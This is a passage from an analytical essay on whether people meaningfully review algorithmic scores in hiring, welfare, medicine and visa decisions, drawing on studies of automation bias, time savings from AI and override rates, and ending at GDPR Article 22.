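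But the remaining wrongful refusals are less evenly spread. When officers decided everything, each eligible person had a 10% chance of refusal. Now 590 of them have no chance of refusal, while the other 210 still have a 10% chance and probably a longer wait. Suppose the 800 eligible people come equally from two countries, and the software recognises 370 of the 400 from the first but only 220 of the 400 from the second, perhaps because fewer people from there have travelled before. Officers will then wrongly refuse three eligible people from the first country and 18 from the second. Although the software refuses nobody, applicants from the second country now have six times as many wrongful refusals as those from the first. Both countries still do better than before, when each had 40.

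One-sided automation protects applicants best when there is no limit on approvals. If an employer can interview 60 people and lets software invite 50 of them, only 10 places remain for everyone whose application is unclear. The software's invitations greatly reduce these applicants' chances, even though it hasn't rejected them.

It also matters whom a mistaken approval harms. In breast screening, women hope for a "normal" result, but a wrong one leaves the patient with an untreated cancer. A rule that lets software give only good news would protect visa applicants from its mistakes but leave patients exposed to the most dangerous ones.

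### When the software is wrong about its own certainty

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections when the software's probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different possible answers. Raghu and colleagues had to correct their software's probabilities before they could use them as error rates. Even then, dividing the photographs by the software's predictions of who would err gave much smaller gains than dividing them by the actual error rates.

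Calibration doesn't solve this problem, because a score can be right on average and wrong for a particular group. Suppose software gives 1,000 cases a 10% chance of error. It errs on 5% of the 750 ordinary cases but on 25% of the 250 unusual ones, such as applicants with foreign qualifications. That makes about 100 errors, as the score predicts. At the earlier prices of 500 per error and 70 per review, the software should decide alone whenever the chance of error is below 14%, so it would decide all 1,000 cases. But errors on the unusual cases would cost an average of 125 per case, more than the 70 for a review.

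Staff are unlikely to notice, since these cases never reach them. If they check a random 40 of the 1,000, they will find about four errors, as the score led them to expect. A sample of 40 from the unusual cases alone would contain about ten errors and reveal the problem, but someone would have to suspect those cases before deciding to sample them separately.

### A diet of hard cases

Selective automation also tends to leave reviewers with harder cases, because the cases that software can classify with confidence are usually easier for people too. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably why people without scores did slightly better in the second stage than predicted. They expected unaided people to be right 64% of the time on the unclear statements alone, compared with the 68.9% that people achieved on the full mixture. A manager who compared these figures might conclude that staff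 had become worse at their jobs, when they had been given harder cases.

Staff may actually get worse, though, if they stop seeing ordinary cases. A radiologist who reads only suspicious mammograms gets less practice at recognising how much healthy tissue normally varies. If a reviewer's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the expected cost of a review in the example rises from 70 to 120, and the software should decide alone whenever its chance of error is at most 24%. That leaves the reviewer with even harder cases, and her error rate may rise again.

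None of the studies above tested this. The fact-checkers judged only eight statements under each arrangement, and radiologists in MASAI still read every mammogram. A trial would have to give professionals only hard cases for months or years, then test them on an ordinary mix.

An organisation can reduce the risk by sending some clear cases to staff at random, without telling them which ones. At the example's prices, a case with a 2% chance of error costs 10 if the software decides it and at most 70 if a reviewer does. Mixing 50 such cases into the reviewers' work would therefore add at most 3,000 to the agency's costs and also give it a regular check on the software.

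## Whether saved time goes into better judgement

Preselection and selective automation both save staff time, and their defenders say staff will spend it on careful judgement. Testing this claim means working out how much time is left after staff do the extra work the software creates, and finding out how they use that time.

### The hours that remain

Suppose a small employer receives 300 applications and its recruiter spends four minutes on each, or 20 hours in all. The employer buys software that picks out 60 applications for her to read, which takes four hours. She also spends 30 seconds checking each of the 240 rejections, which takes another two hours. The work now takes six hours, so she has gained 14 hours.

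The saving shrinks as applications increase. If twice as many people apply, the work takes 12 hours and only eight of her original 20 hours are free.

| | 300 applications | 600 applications | 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the shortlist (a fifth of applications) | 4 hours | 8 hours | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Checking the rejections | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Left over from the original 20 hours | 14 hours | 8 hours | 0 |
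| Extra time available per shortlisted application | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 0 |

The employer could fairly assess the purchase by comparing it with the 40 hours needed to read all 600 applications, which gives a saving of 28 hours. But the recruiter never had 40 hours. With the software, she can give each person on the shortlist 18 minutes instead of four when there are 300 applications, but only eight when there are 600. Applications per vacancy at British graduate employers have risen by more than half since 2022/3, so an employer that measures the time saved only once may find much of it gone a few years later.

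A full account of the time saved would also subtract the time staff spend correcting data, answering complaints and testing updates. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, cite earlier research in which digital tools left caseworkers with more data to enter and clean, more time at a screen and less time face to face with clients.

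The recruiter or her employer can use the 14 hours in five main ways. She can take more care over each applicant on the shortlist, handle more vacancies, or move to other duties such as training managers. Her employer can have fewer recruiters. Or she can work a shorter day or take longer breaks.

Of the uses of saved time, only taking more care over each case directly supports the claim that software improves judgement. Handling more vacancies may spare other applicants a long wait, and training managers may do more good than a second look at a CV. But saved time can't improve judgements about these 60 applicants if it goes to other work.

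### What workers report

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) is the largest study of what workers do with the time they save. It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which AI chatbots should be useful, including personnel specialists, legal professionals, financial advisers and office clerks.

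Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. About 30% spent more time on the task the chatbot had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure time. Some evidently gave more than one answer.

The 30% come closest to taking more care per case, but some of them may simply have done more of the same work. A clerk who saves time on letters could improve each letter or write extra ones. The 85% are even harder to interpret, because a recruiter who moves from sorting CVs to interviewing would give the same answer as one who moves to filling in reports. Humlum himself raises this problem in remarks quoted by Futurism, where he asks whether the task that gets the saved time is productive.

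Some of the saved time goes into work that AI creates. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users reported new workloads. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved checking the AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. The extra work can also fall on people who save no time. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. Recruiters also have extra work when they receive more applications because candidates write them with AI.

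The savings were also small. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average at 3% of working time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. When they compared users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out average effects above 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't cut jobs either. So by December 2024, employers had not generally used the savings to cut staff or paid hours. Chatbots have improved a great deal since, so the savings and employers' response to them may now be larger.

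The Danish study measured quality only by asking users whether their work had improved. A recruiter may believe she now chooses better people, but she never sees how the people she rejected would have done.

A Korean survey suggests that workers keep more of the time for themselves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, asked 5,512 workers in mid-2025 how AI had changed the time each of their main tasks took. Those who had used it in the previous week saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, although about half saved almost no time. The workers also estimated their current output relative to a pre-AI level of 100.

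The correlation between the time people saved and the increase in output they reported was 0.008, practically zero. If they had used the saved time to produce more, those who saved the most should have reported the largest increases. Suh and Oh, of South Korea's central bank, conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure during working hours.

The Danish workers had to say directly what they did with the saved time, and few people like to admit in a survey that they idle. The Korean method avoids this problem, but it measures the volume of work rather than its quality. Suppose a recruiter saves an hour on writing emails and spends it rereading the same 60 applications. She would report less time on emails and no increase in output, as would a colleague who spent the hour on a break.

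Official American figures measure speed. In *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, Stepler (2026) reports for the US Census Bureau that about a third of workers who had recently used AI said they completed tasks one to two hours faster. This is again the workers' own estimate, and it doesn't measure the quality of their decisions.

### What logs and diaries record

Workers may misjudge how much time they save, so records of their behaviour are better evidence. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. The researchers, most of whom work for Microsoft, gave a random half of the workers access to Copilot, the company's AI assistant for email, meetings and documents. Microsoft's software logged when participants opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents.

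In the latest version of the paper, workers who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. In a version from May 2025, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email before the experiment. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average, and by 3.6 hours for people who used it in at least half the weeks. These regular users replied to about as many email conversations as before. They also gained about four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email.

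Recruiters need uninterrupted time to read difficult applications, but the researchers couldn't tell from the logs how people used that time, because they never saw the content of anyone's work. They found no clear change in the time people spent in meetings or the number of documents they completed, and no sign that people took on new responsibilities. The experiment measured only time and activity, so it left open whether anyone made better decisions.

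Even a useful tool may not save time. Participants used Copilot most often for meetings, yet their meetings took as long as before. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier analysis of this tool, suggests that when AI makes meetings more useful, people may move more work into them. The same could happen with job interviews. If software writes up each interview, a manager may ask for five candidates instead of three, and the recruiter will be as busy as before.

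AI may also be associated with a longer working day. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied diaries from 2004 to 2023 in which about 124,000 Americans recorded how they had spent the previous day, in 15-minute intervals. They compared occupations by their exposure to AI, which they estimated by matching descriptions of each job's tasks with AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, being in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure rather than the 25th was associated with an additional 3.75 hours of work a week.

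Jiang and colleagues offer several explanations. An hour of work may be worth more when AI makes it more productive, and AI can make it easier for employers to monitor effort. The increase was larger where workers had little bargaining power, which suggests they couldn't insist on taking the gain as time off.

But the diaries cover only about a year after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers knew people's jobs but not whether they used AI. The result may also conflict less with the Danish one than it seems, because Danish registers contain recorded hours, while a diary can include an evening of unpaid work at home. Gans warns that payroll records miss changes in such work. Neither source can show whether people who work longer decide more carefully or just decide more cases.

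### Doctors and AI note-taking

AI note-taking in medicine seems a good test of the argument, because the software takes over a clerical task while the doctor still makes the diagnosis. The software drafts notes from what is said in a consultation, and the doctor then corrects them.

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a test in simulated primary care visits. Writing notes took up 36.3% of a visit without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one. In a 20-minute visit, that would free about five minutes. The visits didn't become significantly shorter, so some of this time may have gone to the patient. But the visits were simulated, and the timings don't show whether doctors used the extra minutes to ask better questions.

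In field studies, doctors who used AI note-taking programs felt less burdened, but it is less certain that they saved time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient doctors to one of two such programs or to their usual methods. Doctors with either program rated their work as significantly less demanding, and their exhaustion also fell. Across studies of these tools, however, there is only low-certainty evidence that they reduce documentation time, and an increase is also plausible. The review also found one study in which AI for reading medical images added to workloads, and one in which AI for sepsis warnings did.

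The reported savings may also depend on how much doctors use the software. According to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, earlier studies found the largest benefits among doctors who used it for at least 60% to 70% of their notes. The software may suit these doctors best, so a hospital that made everyone use it might save less time per doctor.

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* comes closest to showing more care per case. The study followed 263 doctors and other clinicians at six health care systems for 30 days. Burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Clinicians spent less time on notes after hours, and their focused attention on patients improved. The study wasn't randomised, and over such a short period, enthusiasm about a new tool could explain some of the change. More attention also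 may not lead to better diagnoses, so testing whether judgement improved would require checking the diagnoses, for example by counting missed conditions.

These results suggest that handing over notes can make doctors' work less tiring. That may well help their judgement, since a doctor who isn't exhausted is probably less likely to miss something, but none of the results measures the accuracy of doctors' decisions.

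### Welfare decisions in Trelleborg

Trelleborg, an industrial town of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, was the country's first municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, a short-term payment for people who can't otherwise support themselves. Sweden's association of local authorities promotes such software as a way to save time for "value-adding activities". *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) examines what happened to caseworkers after Trelleborg introduced its software in early 2017.

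The municipality filmed a caseworker at the computer and programmed the software to repeat the same steps. It copies details from an online application into the case system, gathers information about the applicant's finances and checks that she has a plan for finding work. According to municipal reports, the software plays some part in 85% of digital applications and handles 30% entirely. Approvals were easier to program than refusals, so caseworkers still deal with complicated refusals and with appeals.

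Staff said they now had more time for hard cases. They could study appeals and expert opinions, and help develop the software. With fewer face-to-face meetings about payments, many caseworkers could also concentrate on helping applicants find work, for instance by preparing them for interviews and contacting employers.

Some of the saved time therefore went into the kind of work that defenders of automation would want. But much of the work that Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen describe is separate from deciding who gets money. A claimant may gain more from an hour of job coaching than from an extra hour's thought about her application. That would be a good reason to automate, though it wouldn't improve the decision on her application.

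Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen also conclude that the caseworkers' primary role as decision makers had diminished, and that they felt relieved of some of the responsibility. One caseworker welcomed being able to concentrate on the rules instead of on applicants who might be "disappointed, angry, or threatening". But an applicant may be angry because her file leaves out something important, and a caseworker who never meets her is less likely to find out.

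Whether software replaced human judgement in the 30% of cases depends on what counts as the decision. Applicants first meet a caseworker who specialises in employment, and together they draw up the plan that the software later checks for. One manager regards this meeting as an important part of the decision, and on that view a person has evaluated every applicant. But the meeting is mainly about work. The software alone then determines whether an applicant's income and expenses entitle her to a payment, so it has replaced the caseworker on the question of money in these cases.

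Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen conducted 11 interviews with politicians, managers and staff, studied municipal documents and tried the online form themselves. They didn't interview any claimants or examine whether decisions were fair and uniform. They report what staff said about having more time, but they didn't time the work.

The municipality reported that more people had become self-supporting and that it was spending less on social assistance. But it had begun emphasising job plans in 2015, two years before it introduced the software, so the software may have had little to do with either change. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen also mention anecdotal evidence that other municipalities could use the administrative savings to cut their social assistance budgets. Caseworkers there would then have no extra time for clients.

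### What a proper test would measure

A test of the argument has to track how people use the saved hours and check the quality of their decisions. The Swedish breast-screening trial came fairly close because it measured both workload and detection, but the AI also marked suspicious areas, which may explain the improvement. In the fact-checking experiment, people who judged only the unclear statements spent about as long on each as people who judged every statement, so dividing the work did not lead them to spend longer on the hard ones.

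A better experiment would randomly assign recruitment teams, or benefit offices, to four groups:

- The first group carries on as before.
- The second gets the software and may use the saved time however its managers like.
- The third gets the software and must spend the saved time on the cases that remain.
- The fourth gets no software, but has extra staff hours equal to the third group's saving.

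In the example with 300 applications, the third group would have 18 minutes for each of its 60 shortlisted applicants. The fourth would have 34 hours for all 300, or almost seven minutes each. If the fourth group made better choices, the employer would learn that it needed more recruiters rather than software. If the third group did better than the second, the software would help judgement only where someone made sure the saved hours were kept for assessing applicants.

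Gans recommends recording how long people spend on each task before and after they adopt AI, measuring the quality of the remaining tasks, and asking workers how intense their work is. The time records should include corrections, complaints and unpaid evening work, and show which cases people spent the saved time on.

Independent assessors could measure the quality of decisions by judging a random sample of applications again, without knowing which group had handled them or what it had decided. The sample would have to include applications that the software rejected, or a team could appear to improve only because its hardest cases never reached it. A benefit office could also count the decisions overturned on appeal, although many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

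The experiment should run for at least a year, since the number of applications and the way people use software can change. In the Copilot experiment, 55% of workers with access used the assistant in the peak week at the start, but about 37% used it in a typical week of the final two months.

An employer that can't run such an experiment can still record how many minutes its recruiters spend on each shortlisted application before and after it buys the software. If the figure was four minutes before and is still four a year later, the saved time has not gone into those applications.

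## Whether people who see a score still judge for themselves

A recruiter may have plenty of time to assess an application and still not judge it herself. If she agrees with the software's score, she may have read the application and reached the same view, or she may have looked only at the score. If she looked only at the score, the software has replaced her judgement, even though the decision is officially hers.

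People who see a score can accept it without checking, follow it only when it fits their prejudices, or overrule it when it is right. An employer needs to know which of these its staff tend to do, because correcting one can make another worse. For example, warning recruiters not to trust the software may make them check scores more often but also overrule more correct ones.

### Accepting a score without checking it

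The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In aviation, people have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and have acted on its wrong advice. The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

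Experts can make the same mistake. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and AI advice sometimes contradicted their initial estimates. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake 29 times, but the other 38 times the experts gave up a correct judgement. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

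Those 38 reversals are about 7% of all assessments. But the total includes assessments in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate of reversals when the AI was wrong was higher.

People may also check less because checking no longer seems worth the effort (effort crowd-out). In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who can either copy the software's answer or check for herself, which always gives the right answer. Suppose she dislikes the effort of checking as much as a 10% chance of a mistake. If the software has an 85% chance of being right about each CV, she checks them all and makes no mistakes. If it has a 95% chance, she stops checking and gets 5% wrong, so the better software leads to worse decisions.

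This result depends on the recruiter checking reliably. If her own judgement were right only 80% of the time, she would do better to copy either program.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 applications for a software job. They had to pick people with good mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because the applicants had taken an international test of adult skills. Recruiters could earn up to $20 for accuracy. Some had no software, while others had a program that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Dell'Acqua told them how accurate their program was and let them practise with it on eight applications before the 32 that counted.

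| Software's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | How often recruiters followed the software | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 72% | – | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% program spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% program, as the model predicts. They were also slightly more accurate, but the one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Their advantage was larger on a ten-point measure that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline statistically significant.

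Recruiters with the 85% program took about as long as those with no software, although the paper's title suggests that good software put recruiters to sleep. Those with the 75% program worked harder than everyone else. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of that group's better results.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Collins also points out that one group read that its software had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read "well" and "some mistakes". This wording may have affected recruiters more than the percentages did. If so, an employer might keep its staff alert by describing good software more modestly instead of buying worse software.

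### Overruling a score that is right

The recruiters' main problem may have been trusting the software too little. Recruiters with the 85% program could have been right about 85 of every 100 applications by copying it, but they were right about only 74, so they must have overridden at least 11 correct recommendations. Recruiters with the perfect program knew it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they rejected its advice on about 15% of applications.

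Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right for this experiment, where recruiters had only a few facts about each applicant and couldn't interview anyone. But recruiters in ordinary offices can ask applicants about gaps in their CVs, and are usually looking for more than mathematical ability.

Other studies find that people reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification and could change it after seeing advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But which mistake is more common depends partly on how often the software is right. If nine in ten recommendations are right, people have nine times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad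 advice.

Nesta's *Decision-making in the Age of the Algorithm*, an older British guide, drew on interviews with frontline public-sector staff who had prediction tools. More than a third ignored their tool, and very few simply deferred to it. Some had practical reasons for not using it, such as one who visited rural schools where the internet connection was often too poor. Trainers had strongly discouraged deference, and several staff expected it to become a problem once the tools were no longer new.

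People can also come to rely on a score less over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. An employer that observes its staff only in the first few months may therefore misjudge how they will use a score later.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI arrangements studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the software's input. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

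People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment with both patterns, which used the same set-up for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

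Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the software. For example, people who are bad at detecting fake reviews probably also can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

The 69% is 14 percentage points above the result for people without the software and four points below the result for the software alone. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether an organisation has to keep a person in charge or could let the software decide.

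The pattern has persisted with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 sampled papers at each step.

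In the newer experiments, people and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of the task. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers, although explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 review. These are comparisons between different experiments, so other differences between them may have caused the better results.

People can also make mistakes when they combine their own evidence with the software's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, background information that the AI didn't have, or both. The background information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinions, although both came partly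 from the same image.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, then sees a shadow on the image that makes the odds four times as high. The chance is now about 31%. If an AI also reports a high risk because of that shadow, its report adds no evidence. But if she treats it as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, she will put the chance at 64%.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, each case should usually go to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI. In their later fact-checking experiment, people also made too little use of the software's predictions.

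### Following the score when it fits a prejudice

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. It can produce unfair decisions even if the software is fair. Suppose software gives low scores to 100 applicants from each of two groups, and ten of the 100 in each group are in fact suitable. A recruiter accepts every low score in the first group but checks the second group carefully and finds eight of the suitable applicants. She wrongly rejects ten suitable people from the first group and two from the second.

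Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, argue that officials may feel less responsible for a decision when a computer seems to be in charge, and that an apparently neutral number can make a prejudiced decision look objective. They tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert.

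The first two experiments involved 605 and 904 members of the public. In the second, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, and this tendency was about as strong when the prediction came from an expert as when it came from an algorithm.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The result might not hold for Dutch officials a few years earlier or for officials in countries without such a scandal.

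None of the three experiments found automation bias either, but they tested only whether people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. An official who accepted both kinds of advice without checking would show no bias on this test, even though she would not be judging the cases herself.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommends 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters can consider these recommendations or go straight to their own search. The search results hide candidates' names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers compared how often recruiters contacted women and men, relative to the number of each with available CVs. A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to be contacted, and a lower ratio means women were less likely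 to be.

| How candidates were chosen | Ratio for women compared with men |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who considered the recommendations and then searched | 0.85 |

The recruiters clearly did more than copy the software. For the 37,070 vacancies where they considered its recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.71 with its top choices alone, but it was 0.85 in the recruiters' final lists. They picked a more balanced group from the recommendations and then added an even more balanced group through their own searches.

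It is less certain that seeing the recommendations made recruiters fairer. Recruiters chose when to use the software and skipped it for 37% of the 58,765 vacancies, partly based on how difficult the job seemed and its industry. The vacancies in the last two rows of the table may therefore differ in other ways. The ratios also don't show whether recruiters contacted the most suitable people.

### When officials overrule software at work

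In most experiments, participants never meet the people they assess. Officials often do, and may learn something that isn't in the software's data. Rambjer (*Prediction versus Discretion*, 2025) examined whether this helps at Sweden's public employment service.

The service's software uses 26 pieces of information to predict whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. It then recommends that the person either search alone or join a programme, such as coaching or training. A caseworker, who sees the recommendation but not the underlying score, meets the jobseeker remotely and decides. The booking system assigns jobseekers to caseworkers roughly at random, so Rambjer could compare caseworkers who often overruled the software with those who rarely did. The data cover 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022.

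On average, caseworkers overruled 13.5% of recommendations, and jobseekers did slightly worse as a result. A caseworker with an average override rate reduced the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with one who never overruled the software. Rambjer found no clear effect after 12 months, but had less data for that period.

By the employment service's own figures, the software classified only 68% of cases correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. Even so, just a fifth of caseworkers did better than the software at choosing people who could find work on their own.

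Caseworkers may reasonably have been trying to choose the people who would gain most from a programme. Even if the software perfectly predicted who would stay unemployed, it wouldn't identify those people, because someone with poor job prospects may gain little from a programme while someone with better prospects may gain a lot. But if caseworkers had chosen well on this basis, employment should have risen, and in the first six months it fell.

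Some overrides worked. Caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected a recommendation for privately run job-search help. Rambjer compared outcomes for the people caseworkers let search alone with those expected under random selection, where 55.6% would have found full-time work within six months.

| Reason for letting the person search alone | Number of people | Share who found work, compared with 55.6% |
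|---|---|---|
| Already had some work or would soon start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Caseworker thought they would probably find work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Jobseeker declined the help | 195 | 32 points lower |

The most successful overrides rested on a fact, such as a job offer. It takes little skill to predict that someone with an offer will probably start work soon, but the caseworker has to ask whether they have one. Caseworkers' general impressions were also better than random choice. Overrides for people who refused help went badly, perhaps because those people needed it most.

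Rambjer also summarises evidence from other public services. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendations made less accurate predictions on average. The managers who overruled job tests in the study described earlier didn't make better hires either. But Grimon and Mills (2025) found better outcomes when child-protection staff worked with an algorithm. Human discretion can therefore help, but an organisation can't assume it does just because its staff have met the people they are judging.

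### Why an override rate proves little

An organisation may point to its override rate to show that people really review the software's recommendations. A low rate could mean the software is good or nobody is checking it. Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, and each overrides 20 of them.

| Office | Software's mistakes | Mistakes corrected | Good recommendations overruled | Mistakes left |
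|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 15 | 5 | 190 |
| Good software, reviewer with bad judgement | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

All three offices have an override rate of 2%, but the reviewer in the first removes most of the mistakes, the reviewer in the second leaves nearly all of them, and the reviewer in the third doubles their number. A higher rate would be no more informative, since the reviewer could be correcting many mistakes or adding many.

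An average rate can also hide large differences between types of decision. The Swedish caseworkers overruled 13.5% of recommendations overall, but the rate was only 9% for recommendations to search alone and 54% for recommendations to join a programme.

In preselection, a recruiter's overall override rate can suggest that she judges for herself even when she accepts almost all of the software's rejections. If the software recommends 200 applicants and rejects 800, she might overrule 100 of the recommendations but only eight of the rejections. Her override rate would be 10.8%, but she would have overruled just 1% of the rejections and might not have read the other 792 rejected applications.

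### Better signs of real review

The time spent on each case can show that nobody reviewed it. A recruiter who approves 240 rejections in 20 minutes spends five seconds on each, too little to read a CV. The small employer described earlier allowed 30 seconds for each rejection, enough to notice an obvious mistake but not to weigh an unusual career. But spending longer doesn't prove that a recruiter judged well. Dell'Acqua's recruiters took about 60% longer with the 75% program than with the 85% one, but were right about equally often.

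Whether a reviewer can judge for herself also depends on what she can see. If she has only the score and a summary written by the same software, she can check whether they agree but can't discover what both leave out. The radiologists improved when they had information that the AI lacked, and the Swedish caseworkers' best overrides came from asking people about their plans. A recruiter should at least have the original application and, in doubtful cases, be able to contact the applicant.

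Agreeing with the software shouldn't be much easier than disagreeing. In the Texas admissions process described earlier, a reader who accepted GRADE's score could stop after about four minutes, while one who disagreed had to do a full review, which took about 20. Rules can also make disagreeing harder. In Sweden, a caseworker needed a committee's approval to give privately run job-search help to someone the software hadn't recommended for it. An employer can reduce this imbalance by asking for a short reason whether people agree or disagree, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests. A reason for agreeing should mention something in the application, since "low score" would only repeat the software's answer.

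*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends that people record their own judgement before they see the software's output. The employer then knows that the first judgement was independent, and can count how often the score changed the reviewer's mind and check whether the change was an improvement, as the pathology researchers did. But this requires reading every application properly, and an employer with 1,000 applications and 50 hours doesn't have time to do that. It could still use the method on a random sample.

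The most direct test is to plant errors. An employer can take old applications from people who later did well in the job, remove the names, give the applications low scores and mix them in with the software's real rejections. A careful reviewer should spot most of them. In the example of the three offices, the careful reviewer corrected 90% of the software's mistakes and the inattentive one 7.5%. If each received ten planted errors of similar difficulty, the careful reviewer would nearly always catch at least seven, and the inattentive one would rarely catch more than two.

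Planted errors also avoid the main weakness of the small random audits discussed earlier, which find too few suitable people to show much about the software or the reviewer. The employer decides how many errors to plant and knows the right answer to each. Adding ten to the 240 rejections would take the reviewer only five more minutes, at 30 seconds each.

The employer should also count how often the reviewer overturns the rejection of an unsuitable applicant, because someone who overturns every rejection would catch every planted error. The planted applications also need to vary, because if they all come from people with conventional careers, the test won't show whether the reviewer would notice a suitable applicant with an unusual career.

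Employers should tell reviewers that some of the rejections are tests, but not which ones. If the software wrongly rejects only one applicant in 200, a recruiter may check applications all morning without finding a mistake, and she has little reason to keep looking. If the employer plants ten wrong rejections among 250 applications, she has an average of one to find in every 25. If she still misses most of them, the employer shouldn't claim she reviewed the other 240.

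## Where the law draws the line between assistance and automated decision

Whether a recruiter really reviews a score also matters in law. The European Union allows software to make significant decisions about people on its own only in certain circumstances, but it places fewer restrictions on people who decide with software's help. Lawmakers and courts therefore have to define when a score counts as the decision. Under some laws, this depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved. Under others, it depends on how much weight the score carried, or mainly on the software's purpose. The same hiring process can thus be an automated decision in one place and assistance in another.

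### Article 22 and the human reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online loan application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

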